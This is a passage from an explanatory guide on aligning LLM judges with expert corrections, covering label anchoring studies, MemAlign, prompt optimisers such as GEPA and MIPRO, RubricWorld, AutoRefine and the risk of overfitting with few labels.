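A retrieved case gives the judge both the facts of the case and its label. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. They had language models approve or deny refund, warranty and claim requests under nine public policies, including those of Airbnb, Steam and Apple. They paraphrased each policy into five or six criteria.

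To test close calls, the researchers selected from 310 requests the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, their main model, approved in one to three of four trials. For each request, they changed a few facts to write three near-copies that should be approved under the policy and three that should be denied. The model then decided the original request with three of these near-copies in its prompt as past cases, either all labelled APPROVE, all labelled DENY, or all unlabelled.

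One guest asked Airbnb for a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved the request in three of six trials. It was then given three weak claims as past cases, such as one from guests who had left the hot tap running for an hour. It approved the request in none of six trials when those claims were labeled DENY, and in all six when they were labeled APPROVE.

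Over all 65 requests, DeepSeek's approval rates were:

| Past cases in the prompt | Labelled DENY | Unlabelled | Labelled APPROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved approval | 6.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| Deserved denial | 32.1% | 58.5% | 76.7% |

Changing the labels from DENY to APPROVE raised approval by 33.6 points in the first row and 44.6 in the second, an average of 39.1.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. Without labels, cases that deserved approval led to an approval rate 23.8 points lower than cases that deserved denial did. Having only ten minutes of hot water, for example, seems minor compared with having no water at all. Yao and colleagues could not tell whether the model was reasoning soundly about what the new request lacked or whether strong past cases raised its threshold for approval. The effect was strong enough to outweigh correct labels. DeepSeek approved 51.5%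 of requests without past cases, but only 40.0% when shown deserving cases correctly labelled APPROVE.

Six other models decided the same requests. In the first set of near-copies, the changed facts often involved a different criterion from the one that made the request a close call. The second set changed only facts about that criterion. The table shows the effect for each set in percentage points, with an asterisk where the 95% interval includes zero.

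| Model | APPROVE labels instead of DENY | Deserving facts instead of undeserving |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 / +51.9 | −23.8 / −12.1* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 / +31.3 | −22.1 / −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 / +23.1 | −27.2 / −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4* / −3.6* | −19.0 / −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 / +36.4 | −19.5 / −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8* / +2.3* | −12.8 / −25.1 |
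| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1* / −7.9 | −27.2 / −41.0 |

The largest Claude and GPT models, Opus and Sol, showed no positive label effect, but the facts affected both. An average effect near zero can also hide increases on some requests and decreases on others. With the second set, APPROVE labels raised Opus's approval rate on 11 requests and lowered it on 20.

Telling the model to ignore the labels helped only partly. In a separate run, the label effect on DeepSeek was 39.0 points. It fell to 21.8 points with a warning that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria take precedence, and to 29.1 with an instruction not to rely on past decisions.

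Labels mattered much less when the cases were less similar. With near-copies of a different request under the same policy, DeepSeek's label effect shrank from 39.6 points to 6.3, and the remaining effect could be chance. The effect of the facts shrank less, from −30.3 to −16.7.

### Retrieved cases and human answers

In those experiments, the researchers chose the past cases. They also built a store of all 780 near-copies and let a keyword search pick the three best matches for each request. When they flipped every stored label, DeepSeek's decisions moved 24.9 points towards the wrong labels. When the store held no near-copies of the request itself, the shift was still 15.6 points. They detected no such shift for Opus or Sol.

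Opus and Sol had a different problem. On the 39 requests where three people had agreed on an answer, retrieved cases with correct labels lowered Opus's agreement with those answers by 19.7 points and Sol's by 15.4, compared with no cases. Flipping the labels to wrong ones then raised Opus's agreement by 12.0 points but lowered DeepSeek's by 23.9.

So retrieving correct past cases can make a strong model worse, but there are several reasons to doubt that ordinary grading would suffer as much.

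A past case changes the model's approval rate most when the request is a close call. If the case multiplies the odds of approval by four, an approval rate of 50% rises to 80%, while a rate of 1% rises to only about 4%. Most of a chatbot's replies are probably clear passes or clear failures, so the average effect across all of them would be much smaller. However, the requests were only loosely selected for being close calls. In further trials, DeepSeek's approval rate fell outside the 25% to 75% range for 41 of the 65 requests, and the label effect on those was just as large.

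The human answers were also debatable. Annotators examined 40 requests, and for 35 of them the policy did not directly settle the answer. Without past cases, Sol matched the human answers in 94.9% of its decisions, so adding cases could lower its agreement much more than raise it.

Two other differences from the shop's setting matter even more. The policies already contained the rules, so the past cases had little to add. A support lead's records contain standards that the rubric lacks. So did the moderators' decisions in Case Law Grounding, which may be why cases helped so much there. The approval cases were also marked only APPROVE or DENY, with no explanation of which fact decided the case. A correction such as "Reassure the customer first" provides that explanation.

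The finding is still relevant, because an expert's corrections are most useful for borderline replies, and a store of edge cases is full of them. The team can test retrieved cases the way it tests new rules, by running the judge with and without them. Yao and colleagues advise repeating such tests whenever the model changes, because even models from the same family behaved differently.

### Earlier scores for the same item

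Sometimes the judge's prompt contains an earlier verdict on the item it is grading, such as when a chatbot rewrites a rejected reply and resubmits it with the old score attached. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* whether such a score acts as an *anchor*, a number that pulls later estimates towards itself.

Eight LLM judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt added that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers chose the previous score at random from below 4, the acceptance threshold, regardless of the text's quality. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average in this condition. Scores fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, and the share of texts they accepted fell by 22 and 14 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B's scores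 fell by only 0.03. The prompt changed in several ways at once, so the previous score may not explain the whole drop.

The same thing happened with pass-or-fail style labels. Kapetanovic and colleagues used 441 human-labeled items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. They asked GPT-4.1 to reconsider 222 items that an older classifier had got wrong. It corrected 21.6% of them when the prompt left out the classifier's label and 11.3% when the prompt included it. On the other 219 items, which the classifier had got right, adding a wrong label to the prompt lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

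A warning to disregard the earlier verdict removed the measured loss of accuracy on the 219 campaign items. On a numerical scoring task, the warning did not help, and asking the model to reason step by step made the drop larger. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant earlier verdicts out of the prompt.

For the shop, this means having the judge grade each revised reply without seeing its old score. The team can also leave the judge's verdict out of retrieved records and show only the message, the reply, the support lead's label and the correction. The study did not test the effect of verdicts on other replies, but little is lost by removing them if the correction makes sense alone. "'Thank you for your patience' isn't reassurance" makes sense alone because it quotes the phrase at issue, unlike "That isn't reassurance."

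## Combining rules and cases in MemAlign, and the results

MemAlign gives the judge both rules and stored cases. A rule affects every reply but may be too broad, while a stored case is precise but helps only when it is retrieved. MLflow has included MemAlign since version 3.9.0 and now uses it by default to align judges. An older MLflow page, *SIMBA Alignment Optimizer*, still lists a different method as the default.

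### The procedure from start to finish

Aligning a judge takes four steps:

1. The team writes a judge with a rubric and runs it on a batch of replies.
2. The expert labels the replies and writes corrections.
3. MemAlign distils the corrections into rules and adds them to the judge's instructions.
4. It stores the most useful records.

The aligned judge then grades each new reply in three steps:

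1. MemAlign retrieves the most similar stored records, five by default.
2. It builds a prompt from the rubric, every rule, the retrieved records and the new reply.
3. The judge receives this prompt and gives its verdict.

Databricks calls the contents of this prompt the judge's *working memory*. When the support lead writes more corrections, MemAlign adds them to what it already has, whereas a prompt optimiser normally has to run again.

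According to Databricks, MemAlign can't align a judge that grades a whole conversation. The shop could use it for its judge of single replies, but not for a judge that decides whether a long exchange resolved the customer's complaint.

### The prompt for one support reply

Suppose the shop's judge has to grade the reply to the customer who was locked out all morning. The team has already asked the support lead how far the rule about reassurance extends. The prompt would contain the following, with the stored messages and replies shortened to a description:

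| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Rubric | Decide whether the chatbot's reply passes. It must be accurate, answer the customer's question and state what happens next. |
| Distilled Guidelines (3) | 1. If the customer reports a problem that is likely to worry or frustrate them, the reply must reassure them before explaining it. Routine questions need no reassurance. "Thank you for your patience" is not reassurance. |
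| | 2. If someone needs to contact the courier, the reply must offer to do it for the customer. |
| | 3. This courier does not deliver to the island on Fridays. |
| Record 1 | Routine password reset. Pass: "Quick and clear. Nothing to reassure them about." |
| Record 2 | Late birthday parcel. Fail: "Reassure the customer first. The explanation comes after." |
| Record 3 | Late parcel. Fail: "Reassure before explaining the delay. 'Thank you for your patience' doesn't count." |
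| Record 4 | Late parcel. Pass: "Short, but it reassures first, and the customer only wanted a date." |
| Record 5 | Missing parcel. Fail: "It tells the customer to ring the courier. We ring the courier for them." |
| New item | A customer has been locked out all morning and needs to change an order before it ships. The reply is "Your account locked after repeated failed attempts. Use the link below to reset your password." |

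The layout of the rules follows MLflow's guide, and the layout of the records is invented.

Record 1 could mislead the judge, but the first rule explains why that reply passed and the one being judged should fail. Records 2 and 3 show the same fault in other replies. If the rule had covered only late parcels, the judge would have had to work out the difference from the cases alone.

Much of the prompt is irrelevant to this customer, including both rules about the courier.

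### The benchmark

Databricks compared MemAlign with three prompt optimisers, MIPROv2, SIMBA and GEPA, all from an open-source package called DSPy. The tests covered five kinds of judgement:

| Category | Datasets | What the judge assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness | FinanceBench, HotpotQA | Whether an answer to a factual question is right |
| Faithfulness | HaluBench | Whether an answer is supported by its source text |
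| Safety | Internal data from Flo Health, a health-app company | Medical answers, on 12 criteria |
| Pairwise preference | Two parts of Auto-J | Which of two responses is better |
| Fine-grained criteria | Ten criteria from Prometheus | Qualities such as humour or cultural awareness, from 1 to 5 |

For each dataset, the researchers set aside 50 examples for alignment and used the rest for testing. They gave the judges these 50 in small batches and measured performance after each batch. The judge model was GPT-4.1-mini, and MemAlign retrieved five records for each judgement. The researchers ran every experiment three times. They measured exact agreement when the verdict was a category and the concordance correlation coefficient when it was a number.

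Most of these datasets are a poor match for the shop's problem. Judging whether a reply is reassuring enough depends much more on one person's standards than judging whether an answer about a company's accounts is correct. The Prometheus feedback came from GPT-4, and Databricks mentions expert annotations only for the Flo Health dataset.

### Cost and speed

MemAlign's clearest advantage is how cheaply and quickly it aligns a judge. With up to 50 examples, Databricks reports these averages:

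| | MemAlign | Prompt optimisers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of alignment | About $0.03 | $1 to $5 |
| Time for alignment | About 40 seconds | 9 to 85 minutes |

This makes MemAlign roughly 30 to 170 times cheaper and 14 to 130 times faster. The averages cover only the ten Prometheus datasets, but the gap is so large that other data probably wouldn't reverse it. With up to 1,000 examples, MemAlign took about a minute and a half, and each round of alignment cost between $0.01 and $0.12.

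For most teams, the computing cost hardly matters. If the support lead spends two minutes on each of 50 corrections, those 100 minutes of expert time cost far more than $5 of computing. The speed matters more, because the lead can correct a reply and see how the judge changes while the case is still fresh. During an 85-minute wait, the lead would probably go back to other work.

But MemAlign makes each later judgement slower, because searching the memory can add 0.8 to 1 second compared with a judge that uses an optimised prompt. At one second each, the extra time cancels the time saved in alignment after about 500 to 5,000 judgements run one after another. The shop's chatbot writes thousands of replies a day, so it could reach that point within a day or two. The delay is a minor problem if the judge grades replies in the background, where it can grade many at once, but a more serious one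 if it has to approve each reply before the customer sees it.

The longer prompt also costs money. If the rules and records add 1,000 *tokens*, the units of text that providers charge for, at $0.40 per million tokens, each judgement costs an extra $0.0004. That uses up the saving from cheaper alignment after about 2,400 to 12,400 judgements. An optimised prompt can be long too, so the real difference may be smaller. The $0.03 covers only alignment, so a team that grades thousands of replies a day should also compare the cost of judging.

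### Accuracy on seen and unseen examples

On the examples used for alignment, MemAlign did best in every category and often exceeded 90%, according to Databricks. The optimisers often levelled off between 70% and 90%.

This test is much easier for MemAlign than for an optimiser, because the most similar record is normally the same reply with the expert's label attached. An optimiser usually condenses its examples into a prompt that leaves some out, so its judge often has to work out the label.

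The result still suggests that a corrected mistake usually stays corrected as more feedback arrives, which Databricks presents as the main point of the test. This is useful because a support lead who had to correct the same reply twice would soon stop giving feedback. But the result doesn't show how well the judge will grade new replies.

On unseen examples, MemAlign beat the optimisers on answer correctness and came close to them in the other four categories. One of those was safety, which used Flo Health's medical annotations, the data most like a domain expert's corrections. The safety result supports choosing MemAlign for its speed, but gives little reason to expect it to judge new replies better than the optimisers would.

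The optimisers might also have done better under other conditions. Databricks ran GEPA on its "light" setting, which limits how long it searches for a better prompt. A longer search might have raised both its accuracy and its cost. GEPA can also learn from written explanations, but Databricks doesn't say in the post whether it gave GEPA any.

MLflow's *GEPA Alignment Optimizer* recommends GEPA for nuanced, context-dependent criteria and detailed written feedback, and suggests MemAlign for simpler tasks. The benchmark doesn't clearly support that division, since the methods performed similarly in most categories. The advice would also be odd for the shop, because MemAlign is supposed to handle nuanced standards and written feedback.

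The early gains from 2 to 10 examples were clearest on answer correctness and the fine-grained criteria. On pairwise preference, MemAlign started lower and needed 5 to 10 examples to catch up. A team with only three or four corrections should therefore test the aligned judge before replacing the old one.

### Removing one memory, and changing the model

Databricks tested MemAlign with only its memory of rules, only its memory of cases, and both. It performed best with both. Databricks explains that without rules the judge loses its general principles, and without cases it struggles with unusual items.

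The same researchers also tried different judge models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best overall. GPT-4.1-mini started low but matched the much stronger GPT-5.2 after 50 examples. If this holds more widely, a team could use a cheap model and make up the difference with feedback. That makes sense when the judge's main problem is a missing rule.

Both experiments used only the Prometheus dataset about technical jargon. GPT-4 wrote the feedback in that dataset, so its standard may have been unusually easy for another language model to learn. The models tested are also old now. In the approval experiments by Yao and colleagues, past cases affected large recent models quite differently from small ones, so a team using a new model can't assume it will benefit as much as GPT-4.1-mini did.

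### The Genie Code study

The best evidence that MemAlign helps align judges with human experts' standards comes from Genie Code, a Databricks product that writes *notebooks* (documents containing code and its results) for machine-learning tasks. For example, if a user asks it to predict which flights will be delayed, it writes a notebook that prepares the data, trains a model and makes the predictions.

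Nosov and colleagues built nine LLM judges, each for one aspect of a notebook, such as how it trains its model or fills in missing data. Each judge scored its aspect from 1 to 3 or marked it as not applicable. Human experts graded 50 notebooks with the same rubrics and wrote a short reason for each score.

The unaligned judges did very well on some aspects and poorly on others. Their mean absolute error was 0.10 or less on four of the nine aspects, but 0.680 on model training, a large error on a three-point scale. They missed subtle technical faults and were generally too generous.

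The researchers then used four-fold cross-validation. Each alignment took about 25 seconds, so all 36 (one per fold for each of nine judges) would take about 15 minutes if run one after another. They also repeated the test with rules alone.

| What the judge assessed | Error before alignment | Error with rules and cases | Result with rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | 0.680 | 0.180 | Error fell to 0.260 |
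| Using the trained model | 0.562 | 0.125 | Error fell by 0.294, not significant |
| Data imputation (filling in missing values) | 0.474 | 0.053 | No improvement |
| MLflow logging (recording experiments) | 0.062 | No significant change | Error rose to 0.396 |

The full method produced statistically significant improvements in the first three judges but not in the other six. Several of those six already agreed closely with the experts, so they had little room to improve.

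On data exploration, however, alignment raised the error by 0.130 from an initial 0.407, the fourth highest, although this could be chance. The human graders disagreed most on this aspect, and Nosov and colleagues think their inconsistent scores gave the judge nothing coherent to learn. Dropping the stored cases may even have helped there. A team that combines corrections from several experts without first checking whether the experts agree could have the same problem.

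Removing the stored cases and keeping only the rules made nearly every judge worse, which surprised the researchers. They had expected the cases to do harm, because 50 notebooks are too few to cover such a varied field and the nearest one might not be very similar. The decline was especially striking for the MLflow logging judge, which had been almost perfect. The rules may have been too strict or too broad, and the stored cases may have shown the judge when not to apply them.

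Nosov and colleagues conclude that both memories, the rules and the cases, are essential, but their experiment supports this only for the cases, because they never tested a judge with cases alone. The evidence that rules add anything to cases comes from a single dataset, the Prometheus one about jargon. A team with few corrections and little time to check how far each rule should extend may be safer starting with stored cases.

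### How far to trust the Genie Code results

The improvements are large, but some of the samples were small. On model training, the judge's total error over 50 notebooks fell from 34 points to 9. Data imputation doesn't apply to every notebook, because some datasets have no missing values. If every score is a whole number, the only sample sizes up to 50 that fit both reported errors are 19 and 38. With 19 notebooks, the 89% reduction in error would be a drop from 9 points to 1 in total.

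The researchers also tested nine judges. If alignment had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be

$$1 - 0.95^9 \approx 0.37$$

The chance of three or more would be under 1%, so luck is a poor explanation for the results as a whole. It is harder to rule out for a single judge. Suppose that 8 of the 19 notebooks improved by a point each and none got worse. An exact paired test then gives

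$$p = 2\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^8 \approx 0.008$$

A simple correction for nine tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0056, so the gain on data imputation would narrowly miss significance. With 38 notebooks, the gain would probably be significant by a wide margin.

The confidence intervals may also be too narrow. Nosov and colleagues write that they "generated 100 bootstrapped samples with replacement out of the original 50" and repeated this 10,000 times. One reading is that each resample contained 100 notebooks. A bootstrap resample should be the same size as the original sample, because averages over more notebooks vary less. Drawing 100 from 50 would make the intervals too narrow by a factor of

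$$\sqrt{\frac{100}{50}} \approx 1.41$$

For data exploration, the reported interval for the change runs from −0.33 to 0.09, where negative numbers mean the judge got worse. Widening it by that factor gives roughly −0.42 to 0.18, which leads to the same conclusion. The gain on model training is so large that widening its interval would almost certainly not change the conclusion either. The correction matters more for borderline results, such as the increase in error on an aspect that was already well aligned. However, the sentence is ambiguous, and the researchers may have drawn the right number.

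The unaligned judge's error on data imputation also differed between tests. It was 0.474 in the main test and 0.455 in the test with rules alone. With whole-number scores, 0.474 requires 19 or 38 notebooks, while 0.455 requires 11, 22, 33 or 44. The two tests must therefore have covered different numbers of notebooks, perhaps because the judge marked some as not applicable. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference between an 89% reduction and none, but it makes the comparison less exact.

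A judge that has learned very little can also have a low mean absolute error. If the experts gave 45 of 50 notebooks a 2 and the other five a 1 or a 3, a judge that always gave a 2 would have an error of only 0.10. Showing a judge several past scores could teach it the most common one without teaching it to recognise good work. Nosov and colleagues do not compare their judges with one that always gives the same score, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from learning the most common score.

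The study provides good evidence that 50 scores with short reasons can greatly improve some judges. But it compares MemAlign only with the unaligned judge and with a version of itself, so it doesn't show that MemAlign uses the scores and reasons better than a prompt optimiser would, or than a person who read the experts' reasons and rewrote the rubric.

### Other uses of MemAlign, and evidence from outside Databricks

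Databricks has also used MemAlign to improve agents that do tasks rather than judge them. In the company's *Memory scaling for AI agents*, an agent turned plain-English business questions into SQL queries. Its test score rose from near zero to 70% as the researchers added labelled examples from ten sets of company data. The final score was about 5% better than that of an agent with instructions written by experts. The average number of reasoning steps fell from about 20 to 5, because the agent no longer had to explore each database from scratch.

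The researchers also tried records of real conversations that didn't include correct answers, and used an LLM judge to pick out the helpful ones. After 62 records, the agent's score had risen from 2.5% to over 50%, compared with 33% for expert-written instructions.

A judge is unlikely to gain this much. The agent started near zero because it didn't know what the company's tables contained, which it could learn from a few examples. The shop's judge, by contrast, already agreed with the support lead on 70% of replies before alignment. The finding about expert-written instructions is more relevant to judges. The labelled examples covered more than the rules people had written by hand, which is another reason to keep the original records after distilling rules from them.

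An aligned judge can also guide changes to the product it grades. *Steering Agent Behavior via a Domain Expert-Driven Alignment-to-Optimization Bridge* (Pasfield, 2026) used experts' labels to align a judge with MemAlign, then used GEPA to improve the prompt of an assistant that analyses baseball hitting. The aligned judge scored the new assistant 15.7% higher than the original. If the judge's standards differed from the experts', GEPA could have fitted the prompt to the judge's errors and still raised the score. To check this, the experts would need to compare answers from the two assistants without knowing which assistant wrote each one.

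Pasfield is affiliated with both Databricks and the University of San Diego, and all the other tests of MemAlign come from Databricks, so there appear to be no independent comparisons. The closest outside evidence is for a much simpler method. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), researchers had 30 human-scored answers from an AI system for drug discovery. They put 20 in the judge's prompt as fixed examples, with no distilled rules or retrieval, and tested the judge on the other ten. Its alignment with the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match.

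Scores in that study could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so a gain of 0.06 over ten answers means that about one score per criterion moved half a point closer to the human's. That is too little to establish a real improvement. The study also reports that disagreements about completeness fell from seven to five, but the accompanying bias figures (0.12 and 0.08 in size) match an average over all 30 answers, so the counts seem to include the 20 answers whose scores were already in the prompt.

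A judge with fixed examples would be a useful comparison for any team trying MemAlign. The shop could put the same 16 records in every prompt, which avoids both the search and the risk of a badly scoped rule. If that judge agrees with the support lead on the held-out replies as often as the MemAlign judge does, the shop doesn't yet need the more complicated method.

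## Using labels to optimise the prompt or correct the scores

Some teams have many labels but few written corrections, perhaps because an expert graded hundreds of replies without being asked for reasons. Labels alone can still bring the judge's grades closer to the expert's without changing the judge's weights. The team can search for a prompt that makes the judge's verdicts match the labels more often, or keep the prompt and convert the judge's scores into estimates of the expert's scores.

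### How three prompt optimisers search

A prompt optimiser needs a *metric*, a number that rates each candidate prompt. For a judge, this is usually the share of labelled examples on which its verdict matches the expert's. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (2023) describes an early optimiser, AutoCalibrate, in which a language model drafts scoring criteria, then revises them to raise the correlation between the judge's scores and expert labels. Later optimisers differ mainly in how they propose changes and choose which to keep.

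Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimiser that rewrites the instructions after studying the errors. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, splits the labelled examples into a feedback set, which it uses to improve prompts, and a Pareto set, which it uses to compare them. It then repeats four steps until its budget runs out:

1. It picks a prompt from its pool, which at first contains only the original.
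2. It runs the judge with that prompt on a few examples from the feedback set. The default in DSPy's *GEPA in depth* is three.
3. A reflection model receives the prompt, the judge's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, and rewrites the instructions.
4. GEPA runs the judge on the same examples again. If the score has improved, it adds the new prompt to the pool and scores it on the whole Pareto set.

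At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the Pareto set.

The unusual part is how GEPA picks the prompt to rewrite. Suppose the shop's pool holds three prompts, and the Pareto set has five replies:

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | 80% |
| Prompt B | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 60% |
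| Prompt C | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 40% |

GEPA drops C, because A is right everywhere C is and on two more replies. It keeps B, because only B is right on Reply 5, so B may contain a rule that A lacks. It then picks A or B at random to rewrite, in proportion to the number of replies on which each has the top score, so A has a 4/7 chance and B has 3/7. An optimiser that always rewrote the best prompt would work only on A.

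This seems to help. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA raised the average score on four tasks by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when it always rewrote the best prompt. The tasks included answering questions from several documents and following detailed instructions, but none involved matching an expert's verdicts.

SIMBA, another optimiser in DSPy, looks for examples on which the results vary. By default, it draws 32 labelled examples and runs the judge six times on each. It ranks the examples by the gap between their best and worst results and creates at most seven new prompts, starting from the examples with the widest gaps. To create each prompt, it takes an existing one and adds either a rule, which a language model writes after comparing the judge's attempts, or a successful attempt as a worked example. SIMBA scores the new prompts on the same 32 examples and adds them all to its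 pool. After eight rounds, it tests the original prompt and a selection of the best prompts from each round, at most seven in total, on all the labelled examples and returns the best.

This is poorly suited to fixing a missing rule, because SIMBA learns mostly from replies on which the judge already gives inconsistent verdicts. If the shop's rubric doesn't mention reassurance, the judge will probably pass a cold reply all six times. The gap is then zero, and SIMBA ranks that reply last, below even the replies that the judge always gets right.

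*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, the basis of MIPROv2. MIPRO first runs the judge on labelled examples and saves the attempts that match the labels to use as worked examples. A language model then drafts several sets of instructions, using a summary of the data and some of those worked examples. Finally, MIPRO searches for the best combination of instructions and examples by scoring combinations on small random batches, using a statistical model of the results to choose which ones to try next. Periodically, it tests the combination with the best average so far on the full training set. It returns the combination with the highest score on that full set.

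MIPRO writes all its instructions before the search begins, so it can't use results from the search to write better ones. Its worked examples can also be right for the wrong reason. If the judge fails a cold reply for lacking a delivery date, the verdict matches the support lead's label, so MIPRO may keep the example even though the lead would reject its reasoning. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that worked examples often brought the largest gains, but that instructions mattered more in tasks with conditional rules. A support lead's standards are largely conditional, since whether a reply needs reassurance depends on the customer.

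In tests by Agrawal and colleagues on six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score by 12.2 points and MIPROv2 by 5.6.

### Written corrections in a prompt optimiser

GEPA can use written corrections as well as labels. Agrawal and colleagues suggest attaching human graders' explanations to the training examples so that the reflection model receives them along with the scores. MLflow highly recommends this for judges.

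Prompt optimisers and memory methods therefore overlap. In both GEPA and MemAlign, a language model turns an expert's comments into general instructions. The main difference is that GEPA keeps a rewritten prompt only if it improves the score on labelled examples, a check that MLflow's guide doesn't mention for MemAlign. GEPA also stores no past cases, has to reserve some of its labels for comparing prompts, and takes much longer to run. If it split the shop's 16 records evenly, it would have only eight for choosing its final prompt.

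### Counting what an edit breaks

A rubric edit can raise overall agreement while making some previously correct verdicts wrong. *RUBRICWORLD* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the errors an edit fixes separately from those it causes. In each of five rounds, a language model proposes five edits aimed at one kind of error, such as essays that received a 4 but deserved a 3. A small predictive model, trained on the measured effects of earlier edits, estimates how many errors each edit will fix and how many it will cause. The program tests only the most promising edit. It accepts the edit only if fresh labelled answers show, with statistical confidence, that the edit fixes at least 80% of the errors it targets and makes no more than 8% of the correct verdicts wrong.

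The researchers tested this on one set of student essays and two sets of short answers. These are the rates of exact agreement with human scores, with gpt-5-mini as the judge. APO and GradeOpt are other optimisers that revise the instructions based on grading errors.

| Method | Student essays (ASAP2.0) | Teachers' short answers (EIR) | Students' short answers (ASAP-SAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 18.2% | 73.4% | 7.8% |
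| GEPA | 21.3% | 75.6% | 21.4% |
| GradeOpt | 21.8% | 82.9% | 35.2% |
| APO | 24.1% | 77.3% | 27.6% |
| RubricWorld | 46.7% | 81.2% | 39.2% |

The essay result is less impressive than it looks. Of the 2,596 test essays, 954 have a human score of 3, so a judge that gave every essay a 3 would reach 36.7% accuracy. That is twice the accuracy of the original rubric and well above GEPA, GradeOpt and APO. RubricWorld did learn more than the most common score, because its quadratic-weighted kappa, which is 0 for a constant guess, rose from 0.14 to 0.45. But the original rubric was so much less accurate than a constant guess that the judge may simply have been scoring too high or too low throughout. A numerical correction might have fixed much of that, but Pu and colleagues did not include one in their comparison.

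The acceptance rule is also hard to reconcile with the results. On average, the edits that RubricWorld selected for testing fixed only 16.2% of the errors they targeted, so no more than about one in five can have met the rule's requirement of fixing 80%. It would be surprising if so few edits more than doubled the judge's accuracy.

The method needs far more labels than a support lead could provide. The essay experiment set aside 1,500 labels for acceptance checks and several hundred more for finding edits and tuning the predictive model.

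The study still gives a small team a reason to retest a rule whenever other rules change. In one illustration, the same edit fixed 41 answers and spoiled 10 after one earlier edit, but fixed 7 and spoiled 23 after a different one.

### Labels from outcomes instead of an expert

Labels can be by-products of ordinary work, so they don't have to come from an expert. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) aligned judges at Meta that review code written by AI agents. Its labels included whether the code passed its tests and whether engineers adopted or abandoned the change.

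AutoRefine runs the judge on the training examples. When the judge disagrees with a label, a language model examines the judge's reasoning and proposes edits to the prompt. Every new reason to fail a change must come with a reason to pass one, which keeps the judge from drifting towards rejecting everything. The shop could adopt the same rule, since most of its corrections are reasons to fail a reply.

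Outcomes are noisy labels, because engineers might abandon good code for reasons such as its duplicating someone else's. AutoRefine therefore uses a *teacher*, a model that receives the judge's input plus the outcome. The teacher either explains the outcome or abstains, in which case AutoRefine drops the example. To test this, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random. The teacher abstained on 13 of the 24 adopted changes mislabelled as abandoned, but on only 16 of the 73 that engineers really had abandoned. It rarely abstained on abandoned changes mislabelled as adopted, so the share of wrong labels fell only from 25% to 20%.

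AutoRefine worked well when the labels came from tests rather than a teacher. It used 127 examples to revise the prompt and 85 to choose the final version. On another 85 examples, agreement rose from 0.36 to 0.60 on Scott's pi, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does.

The evidence from adopted and abandoned changes is much more limited. On 17 recent changes, the new judge matched 13 outcomes and the old one matched 10. On 16 changes from older workflows, the new judge matched 8 and the old one matched 12.

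The shop could try something similar with customers who write back to complain, but outcomes show whether a reply worked, which may not be the standard the judge is meant to learn. A customer may complain because the courier lost the parcel, and one who stays silent may still have received a reply that the support lead would fail.

### Overfitting to a few labels

All these optimisers try many prompts and keep one that agrees well with the labels. With few labels, that prompt may *overfit*, meaning that it matches those particular examples by chance and does worse on new ones.

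Suppose an optimiser writes 20 prompts that are all equally good and would each agree with the support lead on 70% of replies in the long run. It tests each on 20 labelled replies. The chance that a given prompt matches at least 18 of them is

$$\sum_{k=18}^{20}\binom{20}{k}0.7^k\,0.3^{20-k} \approx 0.035$$

If the prompts make their errors independently, the chance that at least one reaches 18 is

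$$1 - (1 - 0.035)^{20} \approx 0.51$$

So the team has an even chance of seeing measured agreement rise from 70% to at least 90% with no real improvement. Real candidates share many, but not all, of their errors, which lowers the risk. The number of candidates is realistic, because DSPy gives about 12 rewrites as typical for a medium GEPA run on 100 examples.

Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, use a standard result that limits how much worse the chosen candidate is likely to be than the best one available. With $m$ candidates and $n$ labels for choosing among them, the limit grows in proportion to

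$$\sqrt{\frac{\log m}{n}}$$

Going from 20 candidates to 400 doubles $\log m$, and doubling the number of labels offsets that increase. Halving the limit with the same number of candidates takes four times as many labels. Adding candidates is therefore less harmful than having too few labels.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge prompt that matched the reference scores much less often outside the examples used to tune it. The judge rated the quality of code in 54 directories from 1 to 5. A prompt tuned on 15 of the directories matched the reference scores on 80% of those 15, but on only 51.9% of all 54. These figures imply that it matched on just 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of the drop may be due to a difference in labelling, because engineers scored the 15 directories, while a model tuned to their scores labelled the other 39.

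Wahi also reports six rounds of changes to the judge's prompt:

| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original rubric) | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions to curb leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on the score for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
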